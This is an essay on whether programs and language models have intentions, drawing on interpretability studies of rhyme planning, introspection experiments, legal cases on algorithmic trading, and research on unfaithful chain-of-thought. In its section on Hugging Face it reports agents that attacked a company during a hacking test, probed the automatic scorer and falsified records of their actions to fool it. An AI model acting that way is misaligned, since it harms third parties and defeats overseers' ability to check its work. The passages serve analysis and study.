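The planner passes for some changes and fails for others. When a box on C1 changes the effect of moving east from B1, the planner changes its route. But suppose somebody swaps the motor's wires, so the command to go east drives the robot west. If the robot is on C1 and its goal is D1, the planner sends it to B1, deletes D1 from the plan, finds the plan empty, and stops. It can't adapt because it stores nothing about what its commands do.

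The result also depends on what we count as the policy, as it does in the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues tried on GPT-4, because the planner's stored route changes when it meets a box but its complete rule stays the same. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method is similarly relative, since whether it classifies something as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

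For a thermostat, they suggest including the people who designed it. The designers would have written different code if they had known that the device would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say that a reinforcement learner's training process is also an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it has stopped adapting. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

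This is true, but it makes the test very easy to pass. If the visitors spoke only French, the greeting program's author would have written a French sentence, so the program passes if we include her. A rock that a plumber has cut to fit a pipe also passes if we include the plumber. In both cases the person does all the adapting, which is a good reason to say the intention is the person's.

One way to divide the credit is to ask who has to find out about the change. When a box appears on C1, the route table's programmer has to be told so that she can record new moves. The planner's programmer wrote the search, but she may never hear of this box and doesn't need to. By that standard the planner does its own adapting, at least to boxes. The full table does too, even though the planner worked out all of the table's detours before the box appeared. The causal test detects whether a system adapts,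 and a system can adapt without working out how.

It is also hard to apply to complicated systems. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if, among other things, each agent always chooses the best policy and the experimenter can change how every part of the system responds to the parts that affect it. Xu and Rivera complain that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are difficult to compute in real settings.

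### Determinism and randomness

People often object that a program can't have intentions because it only does what its code makes it do. This is an objection about determinism, which is easily confused with being unresponsive or simple. The greeting program does not respond to its surroundings, but the planner responds to boxes and is just as deterministic. A deterministic program can also have billions of parts, and a program that prints the result of a coin toss can be one line long without being deterministic.

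Suppose the greeting program's author connects it to a radioactive source, so that it prints either "I intend to greet you" or "I intend to rob you" depending on when an atom decays. The code, starting state and other inputs no longer determine what it prints, but it hasn't gained an intention to do either. Similarly, if the planner had an intention, it wouldn't lose it by choosing randomly between equally short routes. Most programs get their "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, so they remain deterministic.

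The definition in *Discovering Agents* covers both deterministic systems and systems that involve chance, because it treats an agent's decision rule as a deterministic function of what the agent observes and an optional source of chance.

An older objection is that machines can't be original. Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that it could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the objection is false if it means machines can't surprise us, because they often surprised him. He thought it a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also considered the claim that machines never do anything truly original, and asked how anyone could be sure that a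 person's original work hadn't simply grown from what others had taught them.

Turing's reply about surprise fits the planner. Its programmer told it to search but didn't tell it to go through B2, and she may not know which route it will take. However, this shows only that she hasn't worked out the result, and the radioactive greeting program would surprise her too. Lovelace's objection applies better to the goal, because the planner never sets its own. But someone can intend to do something that was another person's idea, as a taxi driver intends to reach the address her passenger gives her.

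Somebody might also argue that an agent must have been able to do otherwise, and that determinism makes this impossible. Compatibilists, who think that free action is possible in a deterministic world, understand the phrase differently. In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have done otherwise" may mean that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. The planner could have done otherwise in a similar sense. When it found the box on C1, it sent the robot north, and with the same code, memory and inputs it would always do so. But if its goal had been A1, it would have sent the robot west. The greeting program has no such alternative, because it has no goal or choice that we could change without changing its one instruction.

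A well-known difficulty with Moore's reading concerns freedom, not intention. Someone terrified of snakes might be unable to choose to pick one up, even though she would pick it up if she chose to. It then seems wrong to say that she could have picked it up. Philosophers who think that determinism rules out free will deny that people in a deterministic world act freely or deserve blame, but they don't usually deny that those people intend to catch trains. We also say that Ava intends to catch the 8:15 without knowing whether brains are deterministic.

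Language models can be deterministic too. A model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step picks one. If that step always picks the most probable token, the same text gets the same continuation, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this setting when they asked models to complete rhyming couplets. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities makes the output vary, but it doesn't make the model any more able to plan.

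### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

A program that writes a rhyming couplet could choose each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write the line to end with it. The two methods might produce the same poem, so researchers have looked inside language models to see which one they use.

The strongest evidence of planning comes from the 2025 Anthropic study in which Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer "Austin". They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".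 The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

They also injected patterns for words that the model would not otherwise have chosen. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In a separate test on one poem, they tried the intervention at different places in the text, and it worked only at the line break.

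An engineer can change the planner in a similar way. If she replaces the stored plan B1, C1, D1 with B1, B2, C2, D2, D1 before the robot leaves A1, the robot detours through an empty room. This shows that the stored plan controls the later moves. The full table has no plan for this trip that she could edit. She could change its entry for B1, but that would also affect later trips.

If changing a state changes the action, the state is one of the action's causes, but that isn't enough to make it an intention. Editing the greeting program's sentence also changes its output, which was the difficulty with McCarthy's test for deliberate action. The result with "habit" is better evidence of an intention, because one change affected several words and they fitted the new ending.

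Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the study's evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outside researchers can't examine.

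Maar and colleagues therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). For each of two rhymes, they averaged a model's activity at the end of many first lines. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at a single token while it was completing another couplet. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme could also change, as when one model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even at 1 billion parameters.

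That conclusion is probably too strong. The intervention worked consistently at the last word of the first line, which is the word a model would use to find a rhyme. If you changed the last word on a poet's page before she wrote the next line, you would change her rhyme even if she hadn't planned one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity there. The classifiers worked better for larger models in all three families tested. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78. In Qwen3-32B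 and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change their rhymes.

A model's state can carry information about a future word without helping to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its later outputs from its present state, but the model wouldn't be planning. They say a model plans only if a representation of a future word both causes that word and causes the model to prepare for it.

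Researchers found a simple case of planning ahead in Qwen-3 models, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only if a word like "accountant" follows. When the researchers suppressed the models' internal patterns for the coming noun, the models became less likely to print "an" where it was correct. Boosting those patterns to five times their normal strength corrected many of the models' failures. Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably without the boost.

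Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Pushing the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words in the altered lines did little to set up the new rhyme. With the push still applied, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the words of their original lines. Hanna and Ameisen think these models mostly recognise that a line is about to end and then look back for the sound they need, which is much closer to improvising than to planning.

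Jacopin got negative results for four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word at the line break, it usually came out straight away. In one setup it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. One such line, "Around the beach he soon found out," begins with the injected word but keeps the old rhyme. He also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the line before. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He doesn't think this refutes the Anthropic study, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, since the plan might be somewhere else.

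Successful interventions can also mislead. When Jacopin did change a rhyme, he intervened just before the model produced the rhyming word. The patterns he suppressed and injected had been inactive at that point in the normal run, so he had shown that an intervention could change the rhyme, but not how the model normally chose one. Replacing activity with activity from another run partly avoids this problem, because the model produced the replacement itself.

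These models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so the negative results may not apply to newer models. In the clearest example so far, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to settle on an ending and choose words that lead to it. That is part of what Bratman thinks an intention does, but the commitment lasts only one line, and the experiments didn't test whether it rules out conflicting plans. More experiments could show what such a state does as clearly as the planner's code shows what its goal entry does. But philosophers can read all of that code and still disagree about whether the planner intends to reach D1.

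## Whether saying or seeming to intend is evidence of intending

When Ava tells a friend that she intends to catch the 8:15, the friend has good reason to believe her, because if she had decided on the bus instead, she would probably have said so. The greeting program prints the same kind of sentence, but nobody has a reason to believe it, because the sentence depends only on a single instruction. A programmer could paste that instruction into the thermostat program, the planner or any other program, with or without intentions, and it would print the same words.

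So a report is evidence of a state only so far as the report would have been different if the state had been different. A likelihood ratio measures this:

```
          P(report if the intention is there)
ratio = ---------------------------------------
          P(report if the intention is absent)
```

Suppose the friend thought the odds were 1 to 4 that Ava intended to take the 8:15. If Ava does intend to, she will say so 95 times in 100. If she doesn't, she will still say so 5 times in 100, perhaps to avoid a lift with a cousin. When Ava says so, the friend multiplies her earlier odds by 95/5, or 19, which makes them 19 to 4, a probability of about 83 per cent. For the greeting program, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Running the program forty times doesn't help, because each run multiplies the odds by 1.

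Suppose the planner's programmer adds a line that prints "I intend to go to" followed by whatever is in the goal entry. With D1 as the goal, the program prints "I intend to go to D1." An observer who had thought all 25 cells equally likely now knows which one the entry holds. But the program would print the same words whether the entry is an intention, as a defender of the planning view might say, or only a stored symbol, as Searle would say, so the output is no evidence of which it is.

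### McDermott's complaint about names

The names programmers give to parts of their code can mislead them, even if the program prints nothing. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, complained about AI programs with parts called UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is, he wrote, "merely begging the question", at least until the researcher proves otherwise. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implemented any part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later borrowed the phrase and listed the lure of such names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

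Here is the route planner after the same treatment:

```
G1 = G2(G3, G4, G5)
while G4 is not G5 and G1 is not empty:
    G6 = first item in G1
    if G7(G6):
        mark G6 in G3
        G1 = G2(G3, G4, G5)
    else:
        G8(G6)
        delete G6 from G1
```

Like changing `goal` to `x7`, this does not weaken the case for treating the goal entry as something like a goal, because that case depends on what the entry does.

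The renaming matters more for `shortest_route`, now G2, because the old name suggested that the program searches for short routes. None of these lines shows a search, and G2 might instead look up complete routes in an enormous table. Anyone who claims that the planner plans must also show G2's code. If that code does search, it does so under any name, so McDermott's remedy removes a bad argument for the claim without refuting the claim itself.

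The same test applies to outputs. If the greeting program printed "G0034" instead of its sentence, it would work as well as it did before, but no one would be tempted to ask what it intends.

### How readily people see intentions

Something can seem to intend without using words. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by shifting cardboard shapes a little between exposures. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. When they asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened, 33 described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The one who kept almost entirely to geometry still called the large triangle "he" at the end.

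They told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people. All but one of these women described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, the disc. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two also saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

The viewers in the second group agreed closely about the character of a piece of cardboard, so agreement among observers doesn't show that they have detected a motive. Their stories did depend on what they saw, since the reversed film produced different ones. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movements led to which interpretations, and said they were not trying to find out whether the interpretations were correct. The intention behind the large triangle's movements belonged to the people who pushed the cardboard. A program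 could replay the whole film from a stored list of positions.

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, described in 1966, had a similar effect with typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords, exchanged words such as "my" and "your", and fitted what was left into a stored pattern. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here". If a keyword had several patterns, the program used them in rotation, so it was as deterministic as the thermostat program. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few lines with it. The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. *Anthropomorphism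 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses ELIZA to illustrate how conversation leads people to talk of intentions.

Recent experiments have measured the tendency more carefully. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. For each story, participants set a slider between 0, for a mechanical explanation such as calibration, and 100, for a mental one such as curiosity. The average was 40.73, which leans towards the mechanical, but averages for single stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16 even though they all showed the same robot.

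In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacities from 1 to 100. Abilities such as planning and deciding averaged 59.39, and feelings such as hope and guilt averaged 12.25. The same people answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice that was presented as ChatGPT's but came from earlier human participants. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took the advice more often.

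Other researchers kept the system or its words the same and changed only what people were told about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 470 American participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed the rest no video. Everyone then rated the models on 40 mental capacities, including having intentions. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings overall than the other groups, and the result held up in a second study with 604 people.

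A label can also make people less likely to see intention in a reply. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In one exchange, somebody says he ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The experimenters had supplied every reply, but half the participants believed that a person had written them and half believed that an AI companion had. Participants who believed the replies came from an AI took such replies as irony less often, and two of their brain responses associated with working out irony were weaker.

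In the last two experiments, people's judgements about intentions changed while the thing they were judging, or its words, stayed the same. This makes those judgements poor evidence of intending. Like *Anthropomorphism*, the recent work *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the two matters. It distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people say it is, and points out that the cues people respond to need not track consciousness itself. Some of these cues are easy to add. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" make chatbots seem more conscious. The greeting program's author could have it print "I might be wrong, but I think I intend to greet you", and the program would seem more thoughtful although only its printed text had changed.

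None of this shows that the observers were wrong about language models or iCub. Dennett would say that their ascriptions are justified if they predict behaviour well, but participants in these experiments mostly gave explanations and ratings rather than predictions. Marchesi and colleagues themselves say that people can explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms without the robot having any real intentionality.

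### Language models and role play

Language models learn from text in which people often say what they intend. A model trained on such text will produce "I intend to" in suitable places whether or not it has any state like an intention. We therefore have no reason to treat those words as strong evidence of an intention, unless someone can show what the model's use of them depends on.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should understand a chatbot's talk of what it wants or intends as role play. A chatbot that says it wants to survive is producing what a certain character would say, and the stories it learned from contain plenty of machines that want to survive. In their example, a model playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to questions about it. A person who plays fairly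 chooses the object at the start. But if we run the model's last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so the model wasn't reporting a choice when it said it had thought of an object.

The example is convincing for that game, and it suggests checking in other cases whether anything was fixed when the model said it was. The rhyme experiments showed that sometimes something is. Role play also doesn't make an intention harmless or unreal in every sense. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a model playing a character who wants to survive could do real damage if it can send emails or spend money. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't intend to kill anyone, but he does intend to say his lines, and the role-play view leaves it unclear whether the model has anything that corresponds to the actor.

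### Can a model report its own states?

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare two kinds of self-report. When a model described how it had written a poem, they saw no reason to think the description came from the process that produced the poem. Another model inferred from its own text whether its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each token, was high or low. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting affected the report, but a reader with the same text could have made the same guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the report must depend on the internal state and outsiders must be unable to get the same information without special access.

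Researchers can test for this by changing the state themselves. As in the rhyme experiments, they inject the pattern of activity for a word while the model is working on something else, but here they ask whether it notices anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the instructions tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so in half the trials. The other half are controls, which give the denominator of the likelihood ratio. For full credit, the model must also name the injected word or something close to it. McDermott would have asked the researchers to give the injected pattern a neutral name, such as G0034, because calling it a thought assumes part of what is in dispute.

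In *Latent Introspection*, when the researchers simply asked, an injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" from 0.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A "yes" was therefore 1.5 times as likely with an injection as without one. If injections happen half the time, a "yes" raises the probability that one occurred from 50 to 60 per cent. A "no" barely changes that probability, because the model was almost as likely to answer "no" with an injection (99.7 per cent) as without one (99.8 per cent).

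*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clearer results from larger models. Anthropic, which did the research, said that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected word in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. If a model made such a claim in 1 per cent of control trials, a "yes" would have a ratio of 20, slightly better than Ava's. A "no" would have a ratio of 80/99, or 0.81, which is weak evidence that no word had been injected. The paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

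In another of its experiments, one closer to intention, the researchers asked a model for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply themselves with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes gave a reason for it. The model's answer to "Did you mean that?" therefore depended on its earlier state as well as on the words in the conversation.

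That earlier state need not have been an intention. A woman who has been thinking about bread and then finds she has said "bread" may also believe she meant to say it. The planner with the extra line reports its goal entry correctly every time, but nobody has been persuaded by this that the entry is an intention. The models are surprising because no programmer wrote such a line for them.

### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

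Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of why they gave that answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether such reasoning is accurate in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models a few sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations contained arguments about the subject in favor of A but hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

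In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

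The absence of a reason from a model's written reasoning is also evidence. Suppose a hint appears there only if it affected the answer. A mention then proves that the hint had an effect. Claude's reasoning omits a hint 75 per cent of the time when the hint affected its answer and, on this assumption, 100 per cent of the time when it didn't. The likelihood ratio of an omission is therefore 0.75, so it is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. A model's written reasoning is thus much better evidence for the reasons it contains than against those it leaves out.

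People also give incomplete reasons for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right more often than any other. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. They were wrong about what had influenced them, but they had still chosen a pair intentionally. Models that give incomplete reasons could also be acting for some reason, though we can't tell which from their explanations alone.

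### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, although the obvious suspicion was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

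OpenAI gave the investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research an unusually full record, with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of earlier attempts, so most had expressed both. About 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or earlier records. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation for Redwood Research, also says the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

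The agents' actions support this account even if we don't trust what they wrote. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours they found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. An agent that only wanted answers had little reason to go on. Many kept studying the scorer, and some ran experiments that could make them fail their own task so that others would learn something. This behaviour is much more likely if they wanted to know about the scorer.

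The written reasoning is also better evidence than a statement prepared for an audience. Some agents falsified the record of their actions, but METR saw no sign that they were interested in altering their reasoning. The investigators also found that when agents wrote about tampering with the record, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. This finding is weaker evidence because it depends partly on what the reasoning left out.

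METR was fairly confident about the general picture but cautious about the figures. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. The AI system GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity itself, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

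The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had shut down after the attack. So they couldn't do the kind of test Ward and colleagues proposed, which here would have meant giving an agent all the information it was seeking about the scorer and checking whether it still joined the attack.

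## Whose intention the law looks to when fixed code acts

Some legal rules apply only if a party knew or intended something. If a program did the act, a judge must decide whose knowledge or intention counts. Judges in Singapore faced this problem after two companies' programs traded with each other overnight. The Singapore International Commercial Court decided *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* in 2019, and the Singapore Court of Appeal decided the appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in 2020.

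### How the trades came about

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, which means keeping up a supply of offers to buy and sell. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing offers. Over the next six days, the old offers ran out.

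B2C2 traded on the exchange with a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program normally calculated its price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen wanted it to keep running even when there were too few offers, so he had given it a fallback price. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
if there are too few offers to calculate a price:
    ask 10 bitcoin for each ether
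```

On the night of 19 April, the shortage of offers caused the exchange's software to flag two customers as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, reaching B2C2's offers once it had used up the cheaper ones. The customers paid B2C2 about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the usual price of 0.04 bitcoin each. The appeal judges counted 13 such trades, while the trial judge counted seven.

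Early the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said that filled orders were irreversible.

### Why the case turned on what somebody knew

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. A buyer's mistake doesn't usually cancel a contract, since sellers need to be able to rely on what buyers agree to. But under Singapore law a contract is void if the seller actually knew that the buyer was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if the seller ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

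The trial judge, Simon Thorley, said that the programs "have no mind of their own". He compared them to a kitchen blender. To find out what a blender was mixing and why, one would ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. But a person who switches on trading software may not know why it quotes a certain price. Thorley therefore looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the code.

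Four of the five appeal judges agreed that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. They held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though neither side knew the terms beforehand, because both sides had chosen to trade in this way. B2C2's program was deterministic, and the judges inferred that it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. So they used its offers to work out what he had known and wanted.

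They also had to decide when the programmer's knowledge counted. The law firm WongPartnership's note *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* says they departed from the trial judge by including anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader could discover that an exchange had broken down, leave his program running to profit from it, and truthfully say that he knew nothing when he wrote the code. The morning email didn't count against B2C2 because it came after the trades.

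The remaining question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would pay 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to exploit such a buyer. The majority accepted Thorley's finding that he had not, so the contracts stood. Boonen had thought a trade at that price unlikely, and he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

The majority also reached this result because they thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. This was almost enough to defeat the defence, whatever Boonen knew.

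### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to pass. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or believe that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. When people deal directly, a court considers what they knew about the market at the time. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the usual price will notice. Programs don't notice such things, but Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason why traders should profit from that.

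Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if she had known what was happening that night. He considered the answer obvious, since B2C2 itself had described the event as a breakdown. The majority found this artificial, because both sides had agreed to trade without anyone checking deals beforehand. Mance replied that choosing to use a computer doesn't mean accepting whatever it does when something has plainly gone wrong. He would have let a court refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

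Mance's test seems fairer in this case, and it also works for breakdowns that no programmer foresaw. It depends on what somebody would have known if she had been watching the trade. That hypothetical knowledge may be a good reason to cancel a contract, but it isn't evidence of what the program or its author intended.

### Does code carry its author's intention?

The majority's reasoning suggests that fixed code carries its author's intention, much as a printed sentence has derived intentionality. This is partly right, since Boonen intended to offer ether at 10 bitcoin if the market was nearly empty, and his code carried out that intention while he was away from his desk.

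This was a conditional intention, and the law sometimes treats such intentions as seriously as any other. Ashton describes an American carjacker who argued that he had not intended to kill anyone, because he would have killed only if a driver refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, but other courts have sometimes accepted similar ones. An "if" in a program can likewise express what its author has decided to do.

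But the code didn't show why Boonen had decided it. Quoine's expert pointed out that the program limited how much ether it could sell but not how much bitcoin it could receive, and that Boonen had lowered the fallback price from about 50 bitcoin to 10, which made the exchange less likely to reject the offers. To the expert, this suggested that Boonen wanted such trades to happen. Boonen answered that the limit on ether controlled B2C2's risk, and that a price of 50 was too high to work as a safeguard. Thorley believed him. The program would have run the same way if Boonen had been lying, so the court needed evidence from Boonen himself.

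Quoine's own software is a harder case for the idea that code expresses its programmer's intention. It spent over 3,000 bitcoin from the account of a customer, Pulsar, that held only about 13.5. Quoine's chief technology officer testified that the software had worked as designed, but that its designers had overlooked the need to check the balance. Nobody had intended it to spend bitcoin that a customer didn't have. So even if a program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, as judges say, that may not be what she meant it to do.

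The majority dealt with part of this problem by asking whether a programmer had foreseen the general kind of mistake, not its details. This makes sense for the route planner. When it sends the robot round the box on C1, it does what its programmer intended for boxes in general, even if she never hears about this one. But if a programmer never thought about a whole kind of situation, as with the empty account, she had no intention about it that the code could carry out.

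The planner example also shows that the programmer's intention may not be the relevant one. The programmer intended the robot to go wherever its user sent it, but only the user intended it to go to D1. The majority's approach can allow for this, because they were willing to consider what the person running a program knew as well as what its programmer knew.

The court's task was easier because Boonen had written nearly all the code. If one programmer had set the fallback price, another had studied how the exchange treats borrowers, and a manager had learned about the breakdown, they would together have known enough to see that somebody was about to overpay, but none of them would have known it alone. A court that combined their knowledge would create a state of mind that nobody had. Thorley quoted a remark by the British judge Lord Briggs that courts are used to identifying the governing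 mind of a corporation and will no doubt be able to do the same for robots. That approach might settle who answers for a program, but a company's governing mind may be a director who has never seen the code.

Thorley left open what should happen when a program uses artificial intelligence and "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges also contrasted B2C2's program with ones that develop their own responses. Their reasoning conflates being deterministic with doing only what a programmer decided. The trained thermostat was as deterministic as the typed one, but its thresholds came from the occupants' corrections rather than a programmer's choices. A neural network can also be deterministic after training, although nobody chose the numbers inside it. So a programmer's state of mind is relevant because she decided what the program would do, and a program can be deterministic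 without her having decided that.

Ashton discusses what the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch call a "hard AI crime", an act that would be a crime if a person did it, but which a program has learned to do without its makers or owners telling it to. The owner may not have intended the act, and the law can't convict the program, so there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible.

### Proposals for programs that don't fit the rule

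Ashton wants a definition of intent that courts could apply to the algorithm itself. He takes its requirements from criminal law, where the most serious kinds of intent depend on what the accused foresaw, not on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. For an algorithm, the equivalent of foresight is its own predictions. The intended result need not be likely, since an assassin who shoots from very far away still intends to kill. The agent also need not want the result for its own sake. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official, because that was his means of exposing it.

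A person can intend the impossible, as when someone tries to set off a bomb without realising the explosives are fake. Similarly, if the planner's map left out a wall that cut D1 off, the planner could still count as trying to get there. But to commit a criminal attempt, a person must also have begun to carry out the plan.

Ashton thinks oblique intent, the kind that covers near-certain side effects, may be especially useful for algorithms. A court could establish it without first working out what the algorithm was aiming at.

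One advantage of this approach is that investigators with enough access can check what an algorithm predicted. They can't inspect a person's mind that way, and the judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see his intent. But Ashton recognises that an algorithm that predicts badly, or not at all, might not meet the definition. A developer who feared prosecution would then have a reason to build one that predicted as little as possible.

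Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid this problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that present AI programs don't have intentions as people do, but that this shouldn't let companies escape liability. They would judge the programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and make the people who design and use them responsible for meeting those standards. The law could also presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Like Mance's approach, theirs doesn't require a court to find out what was going on inside a program.

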